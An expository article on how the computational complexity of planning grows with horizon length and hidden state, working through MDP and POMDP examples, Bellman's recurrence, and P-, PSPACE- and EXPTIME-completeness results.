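# How hard planning becomes as the horizon lengthens and the state is hidden

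## Planning problems and how their difficulty is measured

Planning, in artificial intelligence and operations research, means choosing actions in advance to collect as much reward as possible over time. Richard Bellman developed its basic method, dynamic programming, in the 1950s, and in 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis classified several planning problems by how much computation they require. Planning takes more computation when the agent must look many steps ahead or doesn't know the current state of the world. Some versions of the problem need little computation, some need an amount that grows extremely fast with the size of the input, and some can't be solved correctly by any algorithm. An agent facing a computationally demanding version has to approximate, for example by storing estimates of how good it is to reach intermediate stages of a task. The question connecting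 the theorems to the experiments is how far the mathematics forces an agent to do this, and whether the agent must come to want those stages for their own sake.

### When the agent sees the state

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving from s to s′ under a. At every step the agent sees the current state, acts, receives the reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

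Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from a storeroom at the end of a hall. It has a map and a position sensor, so it can always tell which of the two rooms it is in. Driving has a reward of −1 and takes the robot from the hall to the storeroom with probability 0.8; otherwise the wheels slip and it stays in the hall. In the storeroom, driving only bumps the robot into the wall, with the same reward of −1. Grabbing in the storeroom has a reward of 10 and ends the task. Grabbing in the hall knocks over a lamp, with a reward of −8, and the robot stays in the hall. Waiting has a reward of 0 and leaves the robot where it is.

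A policy is a rule that picks an action, given the state or the history so far. The horizon, H, is the number of steps over which reward counts. Many problems add a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The total reward can then stay finite even if the process runs forever, and "horizon" means the number of steps that still matter at a chosen accuracy. If no reward exceeds 10 and γ is 0.9, everything after step H adds up to at most 100 × 0.9^H, which drops below 0.1 after 66 steps. With γ at 0.99, the same accuracy requires 917 steps.

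The value function V*(s) is the expected future reward from state s under the best policy, and Q*(s,a) is the same quantity when the first action is fixed as a. Bellman's insight was that the best reward obtainable in n steps follows from the best reward obtainable in n − 1. As Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, set it out, one starts from V₀(s) = 0 for every state and repeats

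Vₙ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Vₙ₋₁(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. For the robot, take γ = 0.9. With one step left, the best it can do in the hall is wait, so V₁(hall) = 0, and in the storeroom it should grab, so V₁(storeroom) = 10. With two steps left, the options in the hall are:

- drive: −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 6.2
- grab: −8 + 0.9 × 0 = −8
- wait: 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0

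So V₂(hall) = 6.2 and the robot should drive. In the storeroom, grabbing at once is worth 10 and waiting a step first is worth 9, so V₂(storeroom) is still 10. A third pass raises the hall's value to 7.316, because the robot now has time to try again after a slip.

The robot gets no reward for simply being in the storeroom. Driving there comes out best because the calculation uses the value of 10 already computed for that room instead of recomputing what would happen there. Exact planning by this method therefore already relies on stored values of intermediate states. But the 10 comes entirely from the parcel, so if the parcel's reward were zero, the recurrence would give the storeroom a value of zero.

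### When the state is hidden

Now the robot has its map but no position sensor. After each action, a camera returns either "shelves" or "no shelves". It returns "shelves" with probability 0.9 in the storeroom and, because the storeroom door has a window, with probability 0.2 in the hall. This is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which is an MDP plus a set of observations, a probability for each observation in each state, and a starting distribution over states.

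A single signal no longer settles where the robot is, so a good policy may need the whole history of actions and signals. There is a compact substitute for that history. The belief state b is the probability distribution over possible states given everything seen and done so far, and MIT's *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025), a set of lecture slides, states the theorem that makes it useful: an agent that has b can discard the history behind it. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief,

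b′(s′) = P(o|s′) Σ P(s′|s,a) b(s) / η,

where the sum runs over the old states s, and η is the overall probability of seeing o, which makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose the robot starts in the hall with probability 1 and drives. Before the camera reports, the belief is 0.8 on the storeroom and 0.2 on the hall. If the signal is "shelves", the weights become 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.76, gives the storeroom a probability of about 0.95. If the signal is "no shelves", the weights are 0.08 and 0.16, and the storeroom's probability falls to one third. With one step left, grabbing has a positive expected reward only if the storeroom's probability exceeds 4/9, so the robot should grab after "shelves" and wait after "no shelves". This two-step plan has an expected value of −1 + 0.9 × (0.72 × 10 − 0.04 × 8), or about 5.2, compared with 6.2 with the position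 sensor.

Hidden states also make it worth accepting a penalty to gain information. In the tiger problem, a textbook example in the MIT slides, a tiger waits behind one of two doors with equal probability. Opening the safe door earns 10, opening the other loses 100, and listening loses 1 but identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After one growl, opening the opposite door still loses 6.5 on average. After two growls from the same side, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.97, and opening the opposite door gains about 6.7 on average. Listening earns no reward itself, so an agent that looked only one step ahead from the start could not account for the value of the information.

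A POMDP can be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs. Bellman's recurrence still applies in principle, but beliefs form a continuum. Beliefs over two rooms fill the line from 0 to 1, beliefs over three rooms fill a triangle, and each further room adds a dimension. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) describes two obstacles. One is the curse of history, in which the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon. The other is the curse of dimensionality, in which the size of a fine enough grid of beliefs grows exponentially with the number of states.

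One could instead list every plan. A plan for a POMDP is a tree, with an action at each node and a branch for each signal that may follow. With two possible signals, a ten-step tree has 1,023 nodes. If there are three actions to choose from at each node, there are about 10^488 different trees.

But a problem with a huge number of candidate policies isn't necessarily hard. The robot with the position sensor has 3^20 policies over ten steps, about 3.5 billion, and the recurrence finds the best one with sixty small sums. Showing that no comparable shortcut exists for hidden states requires a theory of how much computation every possible algorithm needs.

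### Classes of problems

Complexity theory sorts yes/no questions into classes by how the time or memory needed to answer them grows with the input. Four of these classes are relevant to planning, where the usual question is whether some policy achieves an expected reward of at least a given number B.

P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning time at most n^k for inputs of length n and some fixed k. NP contains the questions for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference between finding an answer and checking it, since filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. In planning, a robot with no camera can follow a fixed list of H actions,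 and checking that list requires only updating the belief H times. With a camera, the robot's plan is a tree, which is generally far too large to write out as a short proof.

PSPACE, the class of questions answerable in polynomial memory, includes questions about such trees, because an algorithm can search them one branch at a time and reuse the same memory. EXPTIME allows exponential time, up to 2 raised to a polynomial in n. NP contains P, PSPACE contains NP, and EXPTIME contains PSPACE. The last containment holds because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations, and it loops forever if it repeats one.

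Problems are compared using reductions. A reduction from A to B is a fast translation of every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so any fast method for B would also solve A. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and everything else in the class reduces to it. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) describes a reduction that turns a logical formula into a planning problem without signals. The best expected reward in that problem is zero exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Finding satisfying assignments is the standard NP-complete problem (3-SAT, in its usual form), so planning without signals is at least as hard. The standard PSPACE-complete problem uses formulas of the form "for some x, for every y, for some z…", whose alternation resembles an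 agent's choices followed by the world's responses.

Undecidable problems, which no algorithm can answer correctly on every input, are outside all four classes. The best-known example is determining whether a given program ever halts.

### What is proved and what is assumed

The time hierarchy theorem, proved in the 1960s, shows that P differs from EXPTIME. Its proof constructs an exponential-time problem that every polynomial-time algorithm gets wrong on some input. It follows, without any unproven assumption, that an EXPTIME-complete planning problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. At least one of the three steps from P up to EXPTIME must also lead to a strictly larger class, but nobody has proved which.

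P versus NP is still open. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post of 3 December by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been resolved. Fortnow believes the two classes differ but does not expect to live to see a proof. A week earlier, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote of feeling for the first time that a proof "is not far", after a run of AI results that included VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) is less optimistic, since the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

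Whether P equals PSPACE also appears to be an open question. Because PSPACE contains NP, a proof that P and NP differ would also separate P from PSPACE, so P ≠ PSPACE is the safer assumption. A proof that a planning problem is PSPACE-complete rules out a fast exact algorithm only if P and PSPACE differ.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, has been disproved. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on n variables, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved it with an algorithm whose exponent is of order n log log n / √(log n), as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The running time is still far more than polynomial, and ignoring constants and taking logarithms to base 2, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2^256. The refutation does not settle P versus NP. Results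 derived from the hypothesis, including a lower bound for POMDPs that Dobson and colleagues cite, may still be true, but they have lost their support.

### How the input is written

All of these classes measure the time or memory a problem needs against the length of its input, so how a problem is written can change its class. The horizon is the simplest example. One million takes a million strokes in unary (tally marks) but twenty digits in binary. Bellman's recurrence makes one pass per step, so its running time is polynomial in the length of the tally and exponential in the length of the binary number. Balaji and colleagues proved that the encoding affects the difficulty of the problem itself, not just the running time of this algorithm: finding the best first action in an MDP is EXPTIME-complete with a binary horizon, but in P when the horizon is polynomial in the size of the MDP. Discounting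 can have the same effect, since a γ extremely close to 1 takes few digits to write and makes an exponentially long future matter.

The number of states can also be exponential in the size of the problem's description. If the robot's building has 50 rooms and 20 doors, each open or shut, there are 50 × 2^20 states, about 52 million. A table must list every state, while a compact description that names the rooms and doors and gives rules for how they change may fit on a single page. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is therefore exponential in the number of doors.

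The usual convention for POMDPs, which Bovy and colleagues follow, is to list states in tables and write the horizon in unary. A unary horizon suits a working agent, which has to act for all H steps anyway and can do some computation at each. The tables, however, give a planner more than it would get in practice. A robot isn't given a list of 52 million states, and real tasks nearly always come in something closer to the compact form.

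### Worst cases and ordinary cases

These results all concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-complete and P differs from NP, every fast algorithm for it fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare or never arise in practice. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, including satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem. It treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, whereas textbooks once presented it as a reason to give up. Conversely, even if P equals NP, the algorithm that shows this could be too slow to run.

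Hard planning instances typically come from reductions that encode a logical formula in a building's layout, and real buildings are not designed that way. Dobson and colleagues argue more generally that real POMDPs often have structure that the worst case lacks, and that the useful work is finding which structure makes planning tractable. A hardness theorem still counts against any claim that one method plans exactly and quickly on every problem.

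When exact planning takes more computation than an agent has available for the tasks it meets, the agent will use some shortcut, whether or not its designers intended it to. It might look fewer steps ahead, plan with a coarser model, or treat its best guess about the state as certain. It might also store an estimate of the value of a subgoal, an intermediate condition such as being in the storeroom, and aim for that. In the worked example, the storeroom's value of 10 still depended on the parcel because the recurrence computed it exactly and could recompute it. An agent that learned a rough value from experience and seldom revised it could keep driving to the storeroom after the parcel had gone.

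## Planning when the state is fully visible

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finite-horizon planning in an MDP is P-complete when the input lists the states in a table and the horizon is polynomial in the size of the input. They proved the same for two infinite-horizon versions, one with discounted reward and one that maximises the average reward per step. People sometimes say that finite-horizon planning in an MDP is PSPACE-complete in general, probably because they confuse it with two related results. Planning is PSPACE-complete when the states are hidden, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved, and when the states are visible but the problem is described compactly and the plan may have only polynomially many steps.

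### Inside P

When the model is written out as a table, planning is in P because Bellman's recurrence solves it in polynomial time. The recurrence makes one pass per time step, and each pass computes a sum over next states for every state and action. A horizon of H steps therefore takes about H × |A| × |S|² multiplications, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is a billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in a few seconds.

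P-complete problems are the hardest ones in P. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis concluded that highly parallel algorithms most likely cannot solve them, so even a planner with many processors would probably have to do much of the computation in sequence. An MDP can represent a circuit of AND and OR gates. Each OR gate becomes a state where the agent chooses which input to follow, and each AND gate becomes a state where a coin flip determines the input. The agent can be certain of ending at a true input exactly when the circuit's output is true. Evaluating such circuits is a standard P-complete problem, so the mixture of choice and chance in an MDP can encode any polynomial-time computation.

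Without chance, planning parallelises well, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed. Let Mₙ(s,s′) be the largest total reward for getting from s to s′ in exactly n steps. Then

M₂ₙ(s,s″) = maxₛ′ [ Mₙ(s,s′) + Mₙ(s′,s″) ],

and separate processors can compute all the entries at once. Twenty doublings cover more than a million steps. The trick fails once moves are random, because the agent can't choose where it will be at the halfway point. The best first half of the plan then depends on the values of all the places where it might end up.

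For a task that runs forever, a planner can skip the passes and solve for the final values by linear programming. The program has a variable V(s) for each state and minimises the sum of these variables, subject to the constraint V(s) ≥ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every state and action. The solution gives the optimal values. For the parcel robot, two constraints hold with equality at the solution, giving V(storeroom) = 10 and V(hall) = −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 V(storeroom) + 0.2 V(hall)). The hall's value is therefore 6.2 / 0.82, or about 7.56, which is the limit that the recurrence approaches.

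Linear programming takes polynomial time even when γ is so close to 1 that the recurrence would need exponentially many passes. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) reports that in practice people more often use the recurrence or policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

Until recently, every known polynomial-time method for linear programming was "weakly polynomial", meaning that the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). In November 2026 OpenAI found an algorithm without this dependence. An MDP's linear program has one variable per state and one constraint per state-action pair, so extra digits in γ now make each operation longer but don't add operations. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture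 Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also describes a new polynomial-time algorithm for two-player zero-sum games with chance moves and perfect information. An MDP is the one-player case of such a game.

### A distant deadline

A fixed but very distant deadline is harder to plan for than no deadline. An agent that runs forever has a best policy that depends only on the current state, but with a deadline, the best action can also depend on how many steps remain. When the horizon is written in binary, the number of steps can be exponential in the number of digits.

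Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis knew in 1987 that this version could be solved in exponential time, but the best lower bound was P-hardness. The gap stayed open until Balaji and colleagues proved that choosing the best first action is EXPTIME-complete.

The exact values can grow too long for the algorithm to run in polynomial memory. Its other memory needs are small, because each pass uses only the values from the pass before, so older ones can be overwritten, and a counter that runs up to H takes few digits. For the robot, the hall's value is 6.2 with two steps left, 7.316 with three and 7.51688 with four. Each pass adds two decimal places, so with a million steps left the exact value has 1,999,997 of them. The number of decimal places grows exponentially with the number of binary digits in the horizon.

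If a planner rounds every value to within ε/H, the errors over H passes add up to at most ε, and the rounded values are short enough for polynomial memory even when ε is exponentially small. The first action it picks then loses at most 2ε in expected reward. So unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME, the hard instances must include some where the best two actions differ in value by less than any such ε, and an agent that chose the wrong one would lose almost nothing. Rounding reduces memory but does not by itself reduce time, because the planner still has to run H passes.

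Balaji and colleagues also considered a way to avoid the long numbers. If some optimal policy always had a short description, and following it produced a random process with only polynomially many states, an algorithm could evaluate every such policy in turn using polynomial memory. Their theorem rules this out unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME, so the best policy for a distant deadline can switch between actions in a pattern that has no such description.

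### From a halting problem to value iteration

The proof starts from a standard EXPTIME-complete question, whether a program halts within an exponential number of steps. Such a program can use an exponentially long memory tape. The MDP has only polynomially many states at each step, which is too few to hold the tape, so Balaji and colleagues store it in the digits of the values.

The construction first splits the tape into two stacks and encodes each as one large integer. In decimal, a stack holding 3, 1 and 4 would be 314, and pushing a 2 gives 10 × 314 + 2 = 3142. Multiplying by ten takes a few additions. The result is a counter program, whose only operations are adding, subtracting, jumping based on a comparison of two counters, and halting.

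Bellman's recurrence has no jumps. It applies the same sums and maxima on every pass. So the next step replaces the counter program with a max-plus program, a fixed list of assignments that use only maximum, addition and, for now, subtraction. To keep track of the current instruction, the program stores a second number Q next to each counter x, equal to x times the current instruction's number. The assignments for instruction p then use the quantity

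max(0, x + min(Q − px, px − Q)).

Suppose x is 5 and the program is at instruction 3, so Q is 15. The assignments for instruction 3 get max(0, 5 + 0) = 5 and take effect. Those for instruction 4 get max(0, 5 − 5) = 0 and change nothing. Comparing two counters works similarly, provided they differ by at least the value of every other counter. Balaji and colleagues ensure this by keeping the two stacks nearly equal in height and scaling up the numbers before each comparison.

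The next step removes the subtractions. An extra variable serves as an offset, and the program raises the offset where it would otherwise have subtracted. The resulting program uses only maximum and addition, and it translates directly into an MDP. Each variable becomes a state, each maximum becomes a choice of action, and each sum of two terms becomes a coin flip.

A two-variable program, adapted from an example in the paper, shows how this works. Each round, x becomes the larger of x + y and y + y, while y becomes x + x, both using the old values. The matching MDP has states s and t. In s, the agent can either move to t for certain or flip a coin to decide between staying and moving to t. From t it always returns to s. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, the first four values of x are 2, 2, 8 and 12. Dividing the nth value by 2ⁿ gives 1, 1/2, 1 and 3/4, which are the agent's best chances of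 being in t after exactly one, two, three and four steps from s. The best first action is the certain move if the number of steps is odd and the coin flip if it is even.

One more translation turns the goal of being in t at the deadline into a reward. Balaji and colleagues replace every move with two steps whose discounted rewards total 1. A move from t gives a reward of 1 on the first step, and a move from any other state gives 1/γ on the second. If the process stops after an odd number of steps, the last step gives a reward only if the agent is in t. The first action that is best for reward is therefore also best for being in t at the deadline, and in the full construction one can tell from that action whether the original program halts.

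The same authors proved EXPTIME-completeness for an even simpler objective, maximising the chance of reaching a target within H steps. Deciding whether an agent can reach the target within H steps with probability 1, however, is in P. They left open how hard it is to decide whether any policy earns at least a given expected reward by a deadline written in binary.

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) builds on the theorem. It considers an agent whose discount factor drops once, at a future step T, and who wants a plan that its later selves will also follow. Finding the first action of such a plan is EXPTIME-hard when T is written in binary, but not when T is written in unary.

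This kind of hardness probably matters little to a working agent, because the theorem applies only when the horizon is exponentially longer than the table. If rounded values are good enough, planning a million steps ahead with 1,000 states and 10 actions takes about 10^13 multiplications, or about three hours at a billion per second.

### Compact descriptions

A large number of states is a more common obstacle. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) argued that MDPs could be solved efficiently in theory but that large ones still needed better practical algorithms. The theoretical guarantee assumes the states are listed in a table.

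*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) describes a planning problem with a set of true-or-false variables. For each action and variable, a small decision tree gives the probability that the variable will be true afterwards. In the paper's example of building a sand castle, digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. An attempt at the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, and a failed attempt destroys the moat half the time. With one attempt left, having a moat therefore adds 1/4 to the chance of a castle. The moat is valuable only because it helps build the castle, and with only four states the recurrence computes this value immediately.

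A machine with 30 on-off switches has 2^30 states, about 1.07 billion. Storing one eight-byte value per state takes 8.6 gigabytes, which is manageable. Ten more switches multiply that by 1,024, and 100 switches give about 1.3 × 10^30 states. No computer can store a separate value for each one, so a planner has to recompute values when it needs them or store something that covers many states at once.

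Sometimes a summary of the state determines its value exactly. For example, if each action flips one switch and the goal is to have all of them on, the value of a state depends only on how many switches are still off, and planning is trivial. Showing that no fast method finds the best plan in every case requires a theorem.

The first such theorems concerned deterministic problems, where chance plays no role. In 1994 Tom Bylander showed that, for problems written in a compact notation called STRIPS, deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. With n true-or-false variables, a plan that never repeats a state has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. A search can therefore guess the plan one action at a time, keeping only the current state and a step counter in memory.

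When outcomes depend on chance, deciding whether some plan reaches the goal with at least a given probability is PSPACE-complete if plans can have only polynomially many steps, and EXPTIME-complete if there is no limit on the number of steps. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 1997) credits both results to a paper that Littman published the same year.

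The idea behind the PSPACE result is to encode a quantified formula as a planning problem. For a formula that begins "for some x, for every y, for some z", the agent sets switch x, a coin sets y and the agent sets z. A final stage checks the rest of the formula. The agent can be certain of success exactly when the formula is true. A planner can also solve such problems in polynomial memory by searching one branch at a time. Without a limit on length, the agent's choices and chance events can alternate for exponentially many steps, which is enough to encode any exponential-time computation. Exponential time is also enough to solve these problems, because a planner can write out the full table and solve that.

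Goldsmith and colleagues pointed out a weakness in these results. They allow plans of any size, and knowing that a good plan exists is of little use if writing it down would take exponential space. They therefore looked for plans of polynomial size and compared the two ways of describing a problem:

| Plans allowed | States in a table | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
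| Any plan with polynomially many steps | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Small plan with loops | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Small plan with branches but no loops | P-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Fixed list of actions | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |

The class NP^PP lies between NP and PSPACE. It contains problems that can be solved by guessing an answer and then checking whether a majority of possible outcomes are favourable. When the planning problem is described compactly, that check is hard even for very short plans. In one proof, the first action sets n switches at random and the second leads to the goal if the switches satisfy a given formula. Finding this two-step plan's chance of success means counting how many of the 2ⁿ settings satisfy the formula.

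The last row of the table shows that a fixed list of actions, the simplest kind of plan, is the hardest to optimise when states are listed in a table. An agent with a fixed list ignores what it sees, so the planner can't compute the best action for each state separately. Ignoring the state also lowers performance. In the sand-castle problem, the list "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.4375. An agent that checks for a moat, digs at most three times and then builds succeeds with probability 0.46875, and it digs only 1.75 times on average.

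### Long plans that are easy to find

The length of a plan is separate from the difficulty of finding it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, all the others must be on the spare peg. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Twenty disks need 1,048,575 moves, or about twelve days at one move per second. Although the rules are short, writing out the moves takes time exponential in the number of disks.

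Still, the Tower of Hanoi is easy to solve. On odd-numbered moves, the agent moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction around the three. On even-numbered moves, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. It never has to compare plans or estimate the value of a position. Because compact planning is EXPTIME-complete, no polynomial-time procedure can produce, for every problem, a rule that is also quick to compute at each move. Such a procedure would solve every exponential-time problem in polynomial time.

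### Which results depend on an assumption

Two of these problems are EXPTIME-complete: choosing the best first action before a deadline written in binary, and planning from a compact description with chance and no limit on plan length. Neither therefore has a polynomial-time algorithm, however open questions such as whether P equals NP are resolved. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) likewise report in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* that optimal policies for some very succinctly described processes provably cannot be computed in polynomial time.

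Bylander's deterministic problem and compact planning with polynomially many steps are PSPACE-complete, so their hardness still depends on P ≠ PSPACE, which is at least as likely as P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it when VP ≠ VNP was proved.

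The unconditional results depend on exponentially long horizons, which no agent could act through except in fairly small problems. For an agent with a realistic number of steps and a compactly described world, the argument that exact planning can't be fast still depends on assuming P ≠ PSPACE.

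## Planning a fixed number of steps when the state is hidden

Hiding the state raises finite-horizon planning from P-complete to PSPACE-complete, even when the input lists every state in a table and gives the horizon in unary. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved this in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* by showing that these problems can encode any quantified Boolean formula and that polynomial memory is enough to solve them.

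### From a formula to a planning problem

The encoding turns a formula into a game against chance. The formula has n variables, each introduced by "for some" or "for every", and m clauses such as (x or y) that must all be true. At the start, one clause is picked uniformly at random, and the agent does not see which. The variables then get their values in order. The agent sets each "for some" variable, and a coin flip sets each "for every" variable, with the result visible to the agent. If a value makes the picked clause true, the process moves to a safe state where no further penalty is possible. If the clause is still false after the last variable, the agent gets a reward of −1. All other rewards are 0.

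The state has to record only the picked clause, the current variable and its value. The version that Bovy and colleagues use has 3nm + 2 states and takes 2n + 1 steps, so the translation is fast. The original takes 2n + 2 steps, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis corrected in *Erratum* from 2m + 2.

Every combination of clause and coin flips has a positive probability, so an agent has an expected reward of zero only if it never loses. The agent does not know which clause was picked, so the values it sets can depend only on the coin flips it has seen. It never loses only if those values make all the clauses true together. A policy that does this exists exactly when the formula is true.

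The formula "for some x, for every y, for some z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)" becomes a POMDP with 29 states and seven steps. The agent should set x to true, which satisfies (x or y). The coin then sets y. If y is true, only (not y or not z) is left, and the agent satisfies it by setting z to false. If y is false, only (y or z) is left, and the agent satisfies it by setting z to true. The agent can satisfy every clause however the coin lands, so the formula is true.

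The result changes if the agent has to set z before it sees y. If it makes z true, it loses when chance has picked (not y or not z) and the coin makes y true, which happens with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If it makes z false, it loses with the same probability, when chance has picked (y or z) and the coin makes y false. The best expected reward is therefore −1/6, which is 1/6 lower than when the agent sees y first, and the reordered formula is false.

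An agent that could see the picked clause would do well in either order, because it could set x or z to suit that clause. Planning is hard when the clause is hidden because the agent must protect against every clause at once while reacting to the coins. A plan that reacts to 20 coin flips may need a separate branch for each of the 2^20 (about a million) possible sequences.

The loss from a false formula can be small. With 100 clauses and 20 coins, the agent might lose only for one clause and one sequence of flips, which together have a probability of about 1 in 105 million. An exact planner has to distinguish that loss from zero.

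### Searching in polynomial memory

A planner can find the best expected reward by going through the possible histories one branch at a time. It helps to work with weights that have not been divided by η. Let w(s) be the joint probability of the signals so far and the current state being s, given the actions taken. The robot's figures of 0.72 for the storeroom and 0.04 for the hall, after it drove and saw "shelves", are weights of this kind. After action a and signal o, the new weights are

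wₐₒ(s′) = P(o|s′) Σ P(s′|s,a) w(s),

and the best reward with n steps left satisfies

Vₙ(w) = maxₐ [ Σ w(s) R(s,a) + γ Σ Vₙ₋₁(wₐₒ) ],

where the last sum runs over the signals o.

To compute this, the planner tries an action, follows one signal to the next level, and continues to the end of the horizon. It then backs up, adds the result to a running total, and reuses the memory for the next branch. It stores at most H levels at a time, each with a set of weights, a running total, and the best result so far. Each step multiplies the weights by probabilities from the table, so the number of digits in each weight grows only in proportion to H. With a unary horizon, this fits in polynomial memory.

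This search saves memory but takes more time. With the robot's three actions and two signals, ten steps give 6^10 histories, about 60 million. Fifty steps give about 8 × 10^38, too many for any computer to go through.

The same method works if the description is compact and the number of steps is polynomial. There may be too many states to store a weight for each, but the planner can add up the probabilities of the possible state sequences one by one. This problem is already PSPACE-complete when the state is visible, so hiding the state does not raise its complexity class. Hiding the state raises the class from P to PSPACE when the world is small enough to list in a table.

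### Why belief states are not a way out

Since a belief state can replace the whole history, a planner can store one value per belief, but this avoids the exponential search only when many histories lead to the same belief. In the tiger problem, ten rounds of listening produce 1,024 possible sequences of growls, but the belief depends only on how many growls came from each side, so there are 11 possible beliefs.

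In other problems, nearly every history leads to a different belief. Suppose coins set y₁ to y₂₀, the agent then sets z₁ to z₂₀, and the formula's clauses are (y₁ or z₁), (y₂ or z₂) and so on. The POMDP has 2,402 states and 81 steps. If the game is still going after the coin flips, the agent knows that the picked clause is one of those whose y came out false, and that all of these are equally likely. Each non-empty set of false y's gives a different belief, so the agent could hold any of 1,048,575 beliefs, and this number roughly doubles with each extra coin.

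This particular game is easy, because an agent that sets every z to true never loses. Methods that treat each belief separately are slow when there are many beliefs, but another method might still be fast. The PSPACE-completeness theorem is stronger because it implies that no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, provided that P and PSPACE differ.

A planner could instead cover the space of beliefs with a grid and treat nearby beliefs alike. If every probability is a multiple of 0.01, the grid has 101 points for two states, 5,151 for three and about 4.3 trillion for ten. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) reports that the number of histories and the size of the grid often grow independently. A problem with a few states can become very hard to solve as the horizon lengthens, while one with many states may have few histories that matter.

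A planner can also store exact values for whole ranges of beliefs. The expected reward of a fixed plan is an average of its rewards from each state, weighted by the belief. For the robot with one step left, if p is the probability of being in the storeroom, grabbing has an expected reward of 18p − 8, waiting 0 and driving −1. The value function is the highest of these lines at each p, so the planner needs only the lines that are highest somewhere. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* credits Edward Sondik with showing in 1971 that a finite set of such lines, or vectors when there are more than two states, is enough for any finite horizon.

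But the set can grow very quickly. The robot has three one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Dropping plans that are never best usually removes most of the set, but many plans may still remain.

Point-based methods keep vectors only for selected beliefs that the agent can reach. Smith and Simmons (2012) point out in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* that, with discounting, a planner can tolerate larger errors at beliefs it reaches only after many steps. Their algorithm keeps upper and lower bounds on the value function, so it can show that a policy is close to optimal for the problem being solved.

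Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also concluded that even unlimited preparation before acting would most likely not let an agent act optimally if it had only polynomial memory and polynomial time for its computations while acting. Suppose that every problem had a small stored table with which an agent could quickly choose each optimal action. A formula would then be true exactly when there was some table with which the agent never lost, whatever the clause and the coin flips. This condition has the form "for some table, for every run", with a single change from "for some" to "for every". Complexity theorists doubt that conditions of this form can express everything in PSPACE, where the number of changes has no fixed limit.

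Longer training can improve an agent's stored values, but if that doubt is justified, no store of polynomial size allows quick decisions that are exactly optimal in every POMDP. An agent that relies on such a store will then sometimes have to use slightly wrong estimates.

### Which restrictions make planning easier

*The complexity of planning with partially-observable Markov decision processes* (Mundhenk, 2000) lists several factors that affect the difficulty of planning, including what the agent observes, how compactly the input describes the process, and which policies are allowed. The problems catalogued in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) range from highly parallelisable to complete for exponential space.

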